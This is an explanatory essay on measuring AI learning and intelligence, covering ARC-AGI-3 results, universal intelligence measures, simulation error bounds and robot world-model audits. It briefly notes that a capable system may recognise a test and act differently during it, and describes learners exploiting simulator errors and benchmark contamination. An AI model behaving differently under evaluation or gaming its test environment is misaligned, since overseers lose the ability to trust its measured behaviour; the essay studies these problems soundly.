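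Developers can remove some of these conveniences. They can delay the score, add errors to it, forbid restarts, or allow the algorithm only 20 hours of practice. Some digital work is already inconvenient in these ways, including AI research, where a large training run takes months and the result may be hard to interpret. Davidson also expects AI to build virtual tasks that resemble real ones, using information from the internet, paid experts and companies that already use AI. These methods address only the differences that somebody has noticed, but developers can at least test for the ones they know about.

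Sceptics quoted by Transformer argue that current models cannot generate data that captures messy real settings until they have been trained on such data. This is a serious objection to teaching a system hospital work in a simulated hospital, but a much weaker one to using simulation to compare learning algorithms. A fictional hospital with invented diseases could show which of two algorithms handles late and unreliable feedback better, even though nothing either one learned there would help a real patient.

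The transformer is some evidence that c need not be large. But it is only one design, and using it to help control robots still required data about robots.

### How many real tasks are enough

Reed quotes Herbie Bradley on whether isolated researchers could judge a learning algorithm at all. Bradley warns against treating AI companies as a black box separate from the world. Davidson answers in a later essay that the researchers would have access to some real tasks they could use to check their progress. In the model above, a real-world task that lacks the usual digital conveniences would give a score without c. Even a few such tasks could expose an algorithm that did well only because its tests were digital.

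AI companies can already test their systems on some real tasks in-house. Reed accepts that coding and some marketing, communications and legal work are exceptions to the argument, because a company like Anthropic can be its own customer. Forethought notes that AI research is another exception, since the company can watch its systems do the actual work and see where they fail. So the sealed data centre that Reed criticises is not quite what Davidson has in mind. But all of this is office work, and a company would need to arrange trials elsewhere to find out whether an algorithm can learn plumbing or nursing.

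Such trials could be fairly small. Teaching a system to be a competent plumber might take thousands of hours of recordings, while finding out which of two algorithms learns plumbing faster might take a few dozen hours with each. The total amount of testing depends on how many rounds the researchers run. If they test every new algorithm on the same five real tasks, the algorithms will gradually become tuned to those tasks too, and the researchers will need new ones. Neither Reed nor Davidson estimates how many new tasks would be needed, although their disagreement depends heavily on that number.

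Reed and Davidson are closer on the stage before the loop begins. Reed told Transformer that AI needs real data even to master AI research, which includes designing experiments, coordinating dozens of projects, running enormous computing clusters and making the chips. Much of the knowledge needed for this work exists only in people's heads. Reed suspects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated the job, the first months of recordings would not be enough. Davidson also considers a data shortage plausible at this stage, because reinforcement learning still seems to generalise only to a limited extent. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads suggest that companies are overcoming at least part of the problem.

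In the Forethought essay, the finished algorithm still needs real data for each job. To learn skills specific to one position in one firm, an AI might have to shadow the only person who has them. Davidson claims that a much better learner would need so little of this data that companies could collect it quickly. If the learner is only slightly better than today's, most of Reed's conclusion follows even if Davidson is right about how learning algorithms transfer.

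### Practising in simulation and correcting in the world

Many people who work on robots take a position between these two. In their approach, a robot practises mostly in a simulator, and engineers then use real experience to correct what it learned. One forum participant in the gym debate described how this might work in a factory. A robot finds chewing gum stuck to a part, something nobody had thought to simulate. It records what happened, software adds gum to the simulated factory, and later robots practise dealing with it before they encounter any real gum.

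Robots can also share what they learn. A reader commenting on an essay by the roboticist Sergey Levine predicts that robots will stumble like babies at first, because they need time to learn from acting in the world, but that each can immediately pass its experience to the others. A thousand robots could therefore make a thousand different mistakes in a day and all benefit from them by the next morning.

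Another comment under Levine's essay questions whether this practice is varied enough. Engineers often randomise details of a simulator, such as friction or lighting, so that a robot does not depend on any one setting. But a robot could practise in 10,000 versions of one kitchen this way and still see only one kind of room. The commenter notes that even with randomisation, the data usually cover only a handful of distinct setups, whereas text and images cover a huge range of languages and subjects.

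Like Davidson, these roboticists expect most practice to happen on computers, and like Reed, they expect the world to keep producing things that no simulator contains. Self-driving cars show how slow correction can be when mistakes are dangerous. Transformer cites a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in which learning to drive took decades, although it followed a path much like the one AlphaZero completed in hours. How much real experience robots need depends on how quickly the surprises become rarer. They will need only a little if they meet far fewer new problems in their hundredth factory than in their tenth, but if every factory brings as many as the last, they will need it for as long as they keep moving to new places.

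## Measuring intelligence inside artificial worlds

Davidson expects researchers to keep whichever learning algorithm scores best on tasks inside a computer. That makes sense only if such scores can show that one system is more intelligent than another. The designer of such a test has to choose which artificial worlds to include and how much each one counts. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed a definition of intelligence that includes every world a computer could run.

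Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from the idea that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In one of their example environments, the player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins after a correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, but a good learner will change its guess if the coins are biased.

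They define the universal intelligence of a policy π as

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the policy can expect in that environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

The weights have to shrink because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. An agent that looks for simple patterns first will do well under these weights. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov, would do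 very badly because it can only play chess. Even a crude program that records which actions have earned the most reward would score higher.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Confirming that a program is the shortest one for its job requires knowing what every shorter program eventually outputs. Some of those programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them all. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) instead estimates the sum from a random sample of environments. Legg and Veness generated random programs in a very simple language and used each one as an environment. Each extra bit makes a random program half as likely, so short programs come up more often, and a plain average of the scores already includes the weights. They discarded any program that took more than 1,000 computing steps in a single turn.

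An agent that acted at random scored zero, as the designers intended. In trials of 100,000 turns, the learning programs finished in the order the researchers expected, with the most sophisticated one first. But that program learned slowly and lost its lead in shorter trials, so the ranking depended on how long each agent had to learn, even when the worlds stayed the same.

Legg and Veness also address the decision that matters most to a developer, which is whether to replace the current version of a system with a new one. They recommend testing both versions in the same sampled worlds, because the variance of the difference between two average scores is

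Var(new − old) = Var(new) + Var(old) − 2 Cov(new, old).

If each average has a variance of 1, the difference between them has a variance of 2 when the developer tests the versions in separate samples of worlds. Testing both in the same worlds reduces this to 0.2 if the correlation between the averages is then 0.9, so the developer needs a tenth as many worlds for the same precision. Random error is therefore manageable, and more computing power reduces it further, but the choice of language is a harder problem.

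### Which worlds count

The length of the shortest program for an environment depends on the programming language, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. The table shows two agents in three environments and the weights that two different languages would give those environments.

| Environment | Agent A's score | Agent B's score | Weight in first language | Weight in second language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
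| 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2^−2 = 0.25 | 2^−3 = 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2^−3 = 0.125 | 2^−4 ≈ 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2^−5 ≈ 0.031 | 2^−1 = 0.5 |

In the first language, A's total is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.8 + 0.031 × 0.1, or about 0.33, and B's is about 0.27. In the second language, the third environment has a very short program, so B leads by about 0.57 to 0.21, even though neither agent has changed.

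Switching languages can change an environment's weight by a large factor, even though the change in program length is limited. A program that translates one language into the other can be added to any description, so the shortest program grows by at most the length of the translator. But K is an exponent in the formula, so each bit added or removed halves or doubles the weight. In the example, the third environment's description becomes four bits shorter, which multiplies its weight by 16. A 100-bit translator would allow a factor of about 10^30. Legg and Hutter accept that a new reference machine can change the relative intelligence of two agents, though they expect the effect to be small for highly capable agents and simple machines.

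In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter showed that for any computable policy, however foolish, some reference language gives it a score almost as high as any policy can reach. Suppose the policy is to press the same button forever. In a suitable language, the shortest programs describe worlds that punish an agent forever if it ever presses anything else, so this policy scores close to the maximum. They concluded that this measure of intelligence is entirely subjective.

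Systems can be ranked without weighting the worlds, but only within a limited set of worlds that somebody has to choose. Under this approach, one system counts as more intelligent if it does at least as well as the other in every world and better in at least one. If A beat B in all three environments above, no choice of language could put B ahead. But Leike and Hutter also proved that no policy can meet this standard against another across all computable environments, because there is always some environment that gives a lower reward for whatever the better policy does differently.

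The choice of language is a judgement about which worlds matter. Legg and Veness point out that a language built around lists would favour agents that are good with lists, while one that resembled the structure of the real world would turn the measure into a simulated version of reality. They used a simple language because a realistic one is much harder to develop. Its designers would need to know a great deal about the world, and their errors would distort the ranking.

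Under the original weights, our world might contribute almost nothing to an agent's intelligence score. Legg and Hutter see no evidence that a computer could not in principle simulate the physical universe, so the universe may be one of the environments in the sum. If its shortest description took 1,000 bits, its weight would be 2^−1000, and an agent could fail completely here without visibly changing its score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

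There is also some evidence that abstract worlds can miss what people are good at. Legg and Veness describe a related test, by Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, in which people did no better than a basic learning program that keeps a table of rewards. Legg and Veness suspect that the patterns in those worlds were too random to suit people. A developer using that test to look for human-like ability could not have distinguished a person from the program. Legg and Veness's own rankings held up under several small changes to the reference language, but they tried only one basic design for that language.

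### Learning unfamiliar games

Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by performance alone, because a developer can raise a system's performance by giving it more practice. A system that masters a game after ten attempts and one that needs ten million would get the same score on a test of their final skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it needed. Legg and Hutter's measure also favours fast learners, since they start collecting rewards sooner, but it ignores how much computation they use. Legg and Hutter argue that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a person just because it had a smaller brain.

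The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has built a series of tests around the efficiency definition. The latest, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), is a collection of small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. Nothing happens between moves, so the player can think for any length of time.

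The designers openly chose the worlds with people in mind. The games involve objects, symmetry, simple physics and characters that pursue goals, but no words, numbers or cultural symbols. To check that two games were different, they looked for a single program that solved both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions. If they found one, the games were probably too similar. They also wanted random play to win a level, other than the easy opening ones, no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

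For each level that an AI completes, its score is essentially

S = (h / a)²,

where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the human baseline, with a small capped bonus for beating the baseline. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, because they require the player to combine what it learned earlier.

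Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them finished it. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore does not mean that a typical person could solve every one. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. Because this leaves out everyone who got stuck, matching the baseline is harder than matching an average member of the public.

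When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% when its reasoning was preserved from one move to the next. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It wrote down the rules of each game as logical statements and invented a shorthand to track what was happening. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with preserved reasoning and 70.3% without it, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard ranking with 81.2%.

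The gap of about 30 points between set-ups shows that the score depends on more than the model. The software around a model, usually called a harness, passes it the state of the game and controls what it can remember. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described how much this mattered for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. One setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other condensed long histories to fit its input. Chollet responded by allowing general settings that any customer can use and excluding harnesses made for the benchmark, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports.

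The foundation had good reason to exclude harnesses built for particular games. In early trials, a harness that Duke University researchers built around a few of the games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. Much of the skill on the first game had come from the researchers. A memory setting that helps with any long task is different, because an employer who used the model would have it too. The 99.9% score is probably a better guide to what Astra can do, while the standard set-up makes comparisons between companies fairer.

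The format in which a model receives a game also affects how well it plays. *DiG-bench* (2026), a benchmark of text-based games with unknown rules, includes an experiment with text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the official test at launch, cleared every level of all five. The two results are not directly comparable, since the official test uses harder private games and penalizes extra moves, and some spatial puzzles had to be changed for the text versions. Still, the model could find the rules in text, so poor reasoning was probably not the only reason it failed on the grids. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) likewise argues that perception limits performance on ARC-AGI-3 more than planning does. The foundation disagrees because models with a good harness have solved games from the same grids.

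Practice on similar puzzles can also undermine any test of this kind. The first two ARC benchmarks used static puzzles, and the foundation believes that developers, deliberately or not, trained models on so many similar ones that the models no longer had to work out much for themselves. While solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to colours by the benchmark's own numbering, although the prompt did not include it. To prevent this, *ARC-AGI-3* keeps 110 of its 135 games private and makes them different from the public ones. This makes memorisation difficult, but a developer could still generate thousands of other instruction-free games and train models on those.

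The results bear on Davidson's hope that models will learn new tasks from material in their input, since a model that works out an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people is doing that. But the test counts only moves made inside the game, not what the model learned beforehand. Today's models have processed vastly more text than any person, so a perfect score does not show that their training algorithm is efficient. The test also leaves out the cost of running the model. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games, while people typically took about eight minutes on each game they solved.

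These worlds also have nearly all the conveniences of digital tasks, including immediate feedback and restarts, so a system that learns quickly in them might still learn slowly on a hospital ward. ARC-AGI-3 can no longer separate the strongest systems in its more generous set-up, and neither can FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that AI has now exhausted. The foundation plans a successor for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

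### Predicting text and events

Some measures avoid the choice of artificial worlds by using evidence from the real one. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token in a text, and its loss is the average of

−log₂ p,

where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gives the right token a probability of one quarter every time, its loss is 2 bits per token. If it improves to one half, the loss falls to 1 bit. Researchers often quote the perplexity instead, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss, so it falls from 4 to 2 in this example. It is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between.

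Loss has several advantages over a set of games. A developer can calculate it in minutes on existing text, without writing questions or timing skilled people, as METR does for its task-length measure. It also changes smoothly, so small improvements show up before a model can do anything obviously new. Loss is one of the scores Patel expects AI researchers to work on.

Developers can also compare a model's loss with the loss predicted by a scaling law, a formula fitted to earlier models that relates loss to computing power and data. Under these laws, each doubling of computing power usually lowers the loss by less than the one before. If a model trained with a new method has a lower loss than predicted, that is good evidence that the method is better, because a model cannot lower its loss on unseen text by exploiting a judge's preferences or a loophole in a game.

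It is much harder to tell what a model with a lower loss has become better at. Suppose a code file contains 1,000 tokens, ten of which reflect a difficult decision about how the program should work. If the probability a model assigns to each of those ten rises from one eighth to one half, its loss on each falls by 2 bits, and its average loss for the file falls by 0.02 bits. An improvement of 0.02 bits on every token, most of which are spacing and routine phrases, would lower the average by the same amount.

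The choice of text also matters, as the choice of reference language did for Legg and Hutter. A company's own code is a sensible test if the company wants AI to help with its research, but it contains little about nursing or diplomacy. If the company keeps adding new code to the test, and AI writes more and more of that code, the text may become easier to predict without any improvement in the model. A fixed test avoids this, as long as its contents stay out of the training data. The text also records decisions that other people have already made, so a low loss does not show that the model would make better ones.

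Forecasting contests avoid leaks completely, because nobody can train on the outcome of an event that has not happened yet. Entrants give probabilities for events such as elections or company results, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. Under a good scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Under the Brier score, for example, the penalty is (p − x)², where p is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For an event with a true chance of 70%, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a penalty of 0.21, while an overconfident one who says 90% can expect 0.25.

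A good result in such a contest is strong evidence because the answers depend on real events, and the questions can cover many parts of life that nobody can reliably simulate. An AI that matched the best human forecasters over many questions would have shown that it can judge what is likely to happen about as well as they can, but not that it can bring about an outcome. For example, it might correctly predict that a negotiation will fail without being able to rescue it.

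Forecasting is also a slow way to improve a system. In the example above, luck on any single question easily outweighs the expected difference of 0.04 between the two forecasters. That difference would reach twice its standard error only after about 85 independent questions. Asking many questions at once helps, but forecasts about the same war or market tend to be right or wrong together, and the developer still has to wait for the events to happen. A developer can get faster feedback by asking an AI about past events that occurred after its training data ends, though even a small leak of later information can spoil the test.

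### Testing a system that builds its successor

Self-improving AI is also difficult to measure. To find out whether version 5 of a system is better than version 4 at improving AI, a developer could let version 5 build version 6. But version 6 matters largely because of its ability to build version 7, so a full test of version 6 would require version 7, and so on without end. In an old forum debate, one participant used this regress to argue that developers can test many things in a sealed computer, but not recursive self-improvement.

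Another participant replied that abilities tend to go together, so nobody has to follow the chain very far. Version 4 could give version 5 programming problems that version 4 cannot solve but whose solutions it can check. This works because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. For example, factoring a large number into two primes can take years, but anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying them. The method works less well for research taste, where the only convincing check may be to run the research programme and wait for the results.

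A developer can also run the chain on small models that take a day to train, by asking version 5 to improve one and then letting the result improve another. This would test several generations in a week or two, although tricks that help small models do not always help large ones. Keeping the old version limits the damage from the regress. If version 6 turns out to be a poor designer, the company loses the time it spent on one generation and can go back to version 5. A capable system may also recognise a test and act differently during it. Developers can make tests harder to recognise by mixing them with ordinary work that looks the same.

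In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Alexander studies agents that have no environment and spend eternity listing mathematical facts they know. He measures their intelligence by how far they can get in naming ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. Alexander proves that if one agent knows another's code, and also knows that everything the other agent knows is true, then the first agent is more intelligent. It follows that no endless chain of agents can exist in which each knows both of these things about the next.

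Alexander takes this as evidence against an intelligence explosion, because a designer would normally know its creation's code and also know that the creation is truthful about mathematics. Alexander allows an exception if two designers each write part of the successor and keep that part secret from the other. But developers today do not know that their systems are truthful about mathematics. They can read every number in a trained network but cannot prove that its answers are always correct. If version 5 solves 9,990 problems out of 10,000, version 4 has good evidence that version 5 is better but no guarantee about the next problem, so the theorem does not apply. A designer can build something more intelligent than itself if it relies on tests instead of proof.

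## When an accurate simulator still misleads a learner

A simulator can produce answers that nobody put into it, but only those that follow from its rules and data. Given the laws of motion and the present positions of the planets, a program can work out the date of an eclipse three centuries from now. By the 1830s astronomers knew from telescope observations that Uranus was drifting from its calculated path, and the search for a cause led them to Neptune in 1846. A more precise version of the same calculation would not have revealed Neptune, because it described a solar system without that planet.

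A learned simulator has the same limit. If an event never happens in its training recordings, and nothing else in them implies it, the simulator has no basis for predicting it.

A developer can at least keep track of which situations the data don't cover well. In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, Kearns and Singh (2002) designed a learner that counts how often it has tried each action in each situation. Once it has tried every action in a situation often enough, it treats that situation as known and adds it to its simulator. The simulator represents all other situations as a single "unknown" state, which gives no reward and has no exit. Kearns and Singh proved that either some policy that stays among the known situations does nearly as well as the best possible policy, or some policy has a good chance of reaching the unknown state soon. The learner can compute either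 policy, but it can find out what the unknown situations contain only by visiting them.

The proof assumes that the learner can recognise every situation and visit each one many times. That assumption holds for a small maze but not for a robot with a camera, which almost never sees exactly the same image twice.

### How small errors add up

Even where a simulator has plenty of data, its probabilities will be slightly off. Kearns and Singh proved the "simulation lemma", which shows that if the errors in each step are small enough, any policy will earn nearly the same total reward in the simulator as in reality. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives the exact maximum difference.

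Let e be the largest share of probability that the simulator misplaces in any one step. If a real robot stumbles on one step in 100, and the simulator is accurate except that its robot never stumbles, then e is 0.01. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor, γ, of 0.99. Any policy can then earn at most 1/(1 − γ), or 100.

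Now imagine running one policy in the simulator and in reality at the same time, with chance events turning out the same way in both wherever possible. After one step, the two runs are in the same situation with a probability of at least 0.99. After t steps, they are still together with a probability of at least (1 − e)^t, which falls to about a half by step 69. While they are together, they earn the same reward. In the worst case, once they separate, one run earns the full reward at every step and the other earns nothing more, like a robot that has fallen and cannot get up. Adding up the steps gives

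|J_sim(π) − J_real(π)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − e)).

With these numbers, the right-hand side is 100 − 50.25, or about 50. A simulator that is 99% right at every step can therefore give a policy twice the score it would get in reality.

The classical form of the lemma allows a difference of γe/(1 − γ)², which comes to 99 here, almost the whole range. It is looser because it counts a new separation at every step, even in runs that have already separated. If γ rises to 0.999, the highest possible score is 1,000, but the classical formula allows a difference of 9,990, compared with 909 for the tighter formula.

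Lobel and Parr also show that nobody can improve on their formula without knowing more than e. In their example, the real agent stays in a rewarding state forever, while the simulated one has a chance e at each step of dropping into a state with no reward. The difference would be just as large with the roles reversed. In many tasks, a small departure from the simulation does much less harm because the agent can recover. For example, a car that drifts a few centimetres can steer back. Long tasks with irreversible mistakes are closer to the worst case.

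Developers rarely know e, the simulator's worst error anywhere, because they usually measure its average error on recorded data. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) points out that a simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about one crucial event. A learner that benefits from the mistake can trigger that event repeatedly.

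### Why a simulator ranks some policies backwards

A developer may not need exact scores, as long as the simulator puts policies in the right order. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Stanford studied when it does in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026). They call a simulator exploitable if there are two policies, A and B, for which

J_sim(A) > J_sim(B) but J_real(A) < J_real(B).

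Excluding cases in which every policy gets the same score, they proved that such a reversal exists in any large enough set of policies unless the simulator ranks every policy exactly as reality does. A set is large enough if it contains a policy and all slight variations of it, such as turning left 31% of the time instead of 30%.

The reason can be shown with a map on which each point is a policy and the height of the ground is its score. Reality and the simulator give two landscapes over the same map, and at any point each landscape has a direction that leads most steeply uphill. If those two directions differ at all, some step leads uphill in the simulator and downhill in reality, which produces a reversal. To avoid reversals, the two directions must agree everywhere in the region, and the researchers proved that the two rankings must then agree over the whole map.

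The result still holds if we consider only the policies that score within a fixed distance of the best, however small that distance is. It also holds for policies that almost always choose the same action in the same situation.

This result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. A simulator that ranks policies differently from reality will naturally get some pairs wrong. The theorem adds that these errors can't just be unequal policies scored as equal, because the simulator must rank at least one worse policy above a better one. Even a tiny reversal counts. A simulator that ranks a policy with a real score of 70.001 above one with a real score of 70.002 is exploitable, though the error wouldn't matter in practice.

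A developer who tries to avoid reversals by considering only a short list of policies has to check each list separately. In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues studied a related problem, in which the environment is right but the scoring rule is wrong. They proved that for nearly any finite list of policies, some scoring rule ranks them differently from the true one without reversing any pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows by example that no such general guarantee exists for simulators. The example has two situations, each with one right action, and three policies. One policy always acts rightly, one always acts wrongly, and one is right in only one of the situations. Every possible simulator puts these three in the same order, so none can rank them differently from reality. The example is therefore no evidence that short lists are dangerous.

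The researchers do offer a weaker guarantee. They define a tolerance ε and ignore any reversal unless the simulator and reality each prefer their own favourite by more than ε. With rewards between 0 and 1, no reversal larger than ε can occur if the effective number of steps, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/e)] / 2.

The safe horizon, H, is 11 steps for an error e of 0.01 and a tolerance of 1. A robot that receives 50 commands a second would reach it in about a fifth of a second. Better simulators extend the horizon slowly, because H grows roughly with the square root of 1/e. Reducing the error tenfold, to 0.001, gives about 33 steps, and a guarantee for 100 steps requires an error of about 0.0001.

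Beyond the safe horizon, large reversals are possible but not certain. The researchers measured them in a few three-state toy worlds, where the highest possible score was 10. In two exploitable simulators, the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, while the formula allowed reversals of up to 8.79 and 8.52. The simulator with the larger reversal was the more accurate one by the measure e. A third simulator misplaced up to 14% of the probability in a step but caused no reversals, because it blurred reality evenly in all directions. So the harm depends on both the location and the size of the errors. These toy worlds cannot show how large reversals are in simulators that people use.

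### Better predictions of a walking robot, and worse policies

Joyjeet Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, examined a simulator that people use, the Robotic World Model. This neural network predicts the motion of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, from its recent motion and joint commands. Its developers trained walking policies inside it. Singh, an independent researcher working mostly on a 2017 laptop, rebuilt the network, trained new versions, and then trained policies inside them. To test whether those policies could walk, Singh built a separate simulation of the robot from known physics. The developers' own policy fell in only one of 80 episodes there, which suggests that the simulation was a reasonable test.

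The first rebuilt simulators were trained on the developers' released recording, which contains 200 seconds of walking and no falls. Policies trained in three of these simulators fell in at most 0.2% of simulated episodes but in all 80 episodes of the physics test. Their simulated scores ranged from 3.79 to 5.13. A policy that Singh trained in the developers' released simulator had a simulated score of only 2.07, but it fell in just 10% of its physics episodes.

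This is to be expected of a simulator whose data contain no falls. The learner made the problem worse by moving away from those data. In simulation, the failed policies went through states and commands that lay 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recording than those of the developers' policy, compared with 1.9 times for the policy trained in the released simulator. A test on the recording could not have revealed the problem, because the errors that mattered occurred in states and commands the recording did not cover.

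Training the simulator on more data improved its predictions but did not improve the policies. Singh used the physics simulation to generate six million steps of experience, including heavy disturbances and attempts by weaker policies. One simulator trained on these data predicted the robot's motion more accurately than the released simulator at 1, 8 and 100 steps ahead. But when Singh ran the developers' good policy in the new simulator, the simulated robot fell in 39% of episodes, compared with none in the released one.

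Policies trained in a similar simulator learned to end each simulated episode immediately. Five parts of the network each make a prediction, and training subtracts a penalty from the reward when they disagree, to keep the learner away from unfamiliar situations. In that simulator, the penalty outweighed any reward for walking. A simulator can thus mislead a learner by penalising good behaviour too heavily, as well as by making bad behaviour look safe. Singh traced part of the failure to two mistakes in how the new simulators were set up and trained, so more data might have worked better without those mistakes.

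Singh then made small changes to the released simulator instead of building new ones. The last experiment, finished in November 2026, used 18 copies, each trained a little further on data from the physics simulation. All 18 predicted the robot's motion better than the original, both one and eight steps ahead, yet 13 produced failing policies. At the original learning rate, 20 small updates were enough to cause failure. The three copies with the smallest error one step ahead all produced failing policies, as did the three with the smallest error eight steps ahead.

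"Better" needs qualifying, because only two of the 18 copies improved on the original at 100 steps ahead, the length of the simulated runs used in policy training. Short tests tend to miss this kind of damage. A one-step test always starts from the robot's true state, but in use the simulator starts each prediction from its previous one, so errors can grow. Elsewhere in the audit, Singh deleted 30% of a network's weights. The network kept 90% of its advantage over a forecast of no change at one step ahead, but only 39% at 100 steps, and by 368 steps it was worse than that forecast.

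Testing further ahead may not be enough either. Among the 18 copies and the original, the rank correlation between accuracy at 100 steps and how well the policies walked was only 0.16, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.65, which is too wide to show whether the longer test helps. Singh also ran the developers' policy inside each simulator and measured how well it followed its commands and how much the five predictions disagreed. Both measures had stronger rank correlations, about 0.8, with how well newly trained policies walked. But this check may detect only how far a copy has moved from the original, and a team building its first simulator may have no trusted policy to run.

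Singh does not know why the copies failed. The extra training may have made the five predictions disagree more, which would have raised the penalty for walking, but this is untested. If so, these failures came from a badly scaled safety measure rather than from the learner exploiting optimistic errors. The policies from the rebuilt simulators are the clearer case of exploitation, because they fell every time while the simulator predicted steady walking.

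The audit covers only one robot with one gait on flat ground. The recordings came from a simulator, and nothing ran on hardware. Singh had computing power for only short training runs, and even the best policies in one earlier experiment fell in 31% to 45% of episodes. All 18 copies were also derived from a single network. The audit therefore proves that short-range accuracy can be a bad guide to the policies a simulator will produce, but not how often that happens.

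### The box that jumped into a robot's hand

Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, found exploitation in a system they later tested on real robots. They wanted a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it off a table. Equations for soft handles and fingers are hard to write, so they trained a large neural network to predict what the robot's camera would see after each command. They first trained it on 16.5 hours of recordings of the robot handling objects with no fixed task. A policy then practised entirely inside this learned simulator.

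The policy found physically impossible ways to lift the box. In one, it moved the hand into the pose of a robot that was already lifting, and the box teleported into its grasp. In another, the box slid towards the hand from a distance. Perhaps the network was trained on many images of a raised hand holding a box and learned to associate the two.

The researchers used the exploit to repair the simulator. They ran the exploiting policy on the real robot to record the movements that the simulator predicted wrongly. They added these recordings to the training data, updated the network, and trained a new policy to see what it would exploit. They did this seven times and collected 4.4 hours of extra data in total. They also had people explore the simulator in virtual-reality headsets to find places where its predictions failed.

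After the repairs, the learned simulator no longer moved the box without contact in the paper's examples. The final policy lifted the real box in 8 of 10 trials, with no practice on the real robot. A policy that copied human demonstrations lifted it in 7 of 10, and ten trials per policy are too few to show that practice in simulation was the better method.

The same experiments show that accuracy still matters. Policies that the researchers trained inside a smaller, less accurate network failed all ten real trials on each of three tasks, including the box. Singh's results are compatible with this, because a bad simulator can ruin a policy even though a better average score for the simulator does not guarantee a better policy.

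Dann and colleagues turn this kind of repair into a general method. They treat simulator training as a game between two players. One player looks for the policy whose simulated and real scores differ most, and the other adjusts the simulator to shrink that difference. They prove that finding this policy is itself a reinforcement learning problem, in which the reward is the simulator's error at each step. A developer can therefore use the errors the learner finds to decide which real data to collect. In a simple two-dimensional test, this reduced prediction error in the important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

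Each round of repair needs data from the real setting, because the simulator contains no data on what actually happens when its predictions are wrong. Collecting that data was safe for the humanoid, since a robot that waves its hand near a box does no harm. Developers could not repair a driving simulator by sending a car onto a public road to try a manoeuvre that works only because simulated pedestrians vanish. In such fields, they would need a test track or a way to recognise the exploit before trying it.

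### Comparing policies and searching for new ones

*World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned simulators for robots that handle objects, warns that a simulator may be useful for ranking policies but unsafe for optimising them. For example, suppose a simulator's scores have random errors that are independent between policies and have a standard deviation of 5 points. The simulator will correctly order two given policies with true scores of 70 and 60 about 92% of the time.

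Now suppose a learner tries 10,000 policies that all have a true score of 60. By chance, the highest simulated score will be about 79. That policy will almost always beat the one that really scores 70, even though the simulator is as accurate as before. Choosing the highest score has selected for the largest error, which is an example of Goodhart's law. A real learner will usually find errors faster than this random search, because each round of training pushes the policy towards whatever raised its simulated score.

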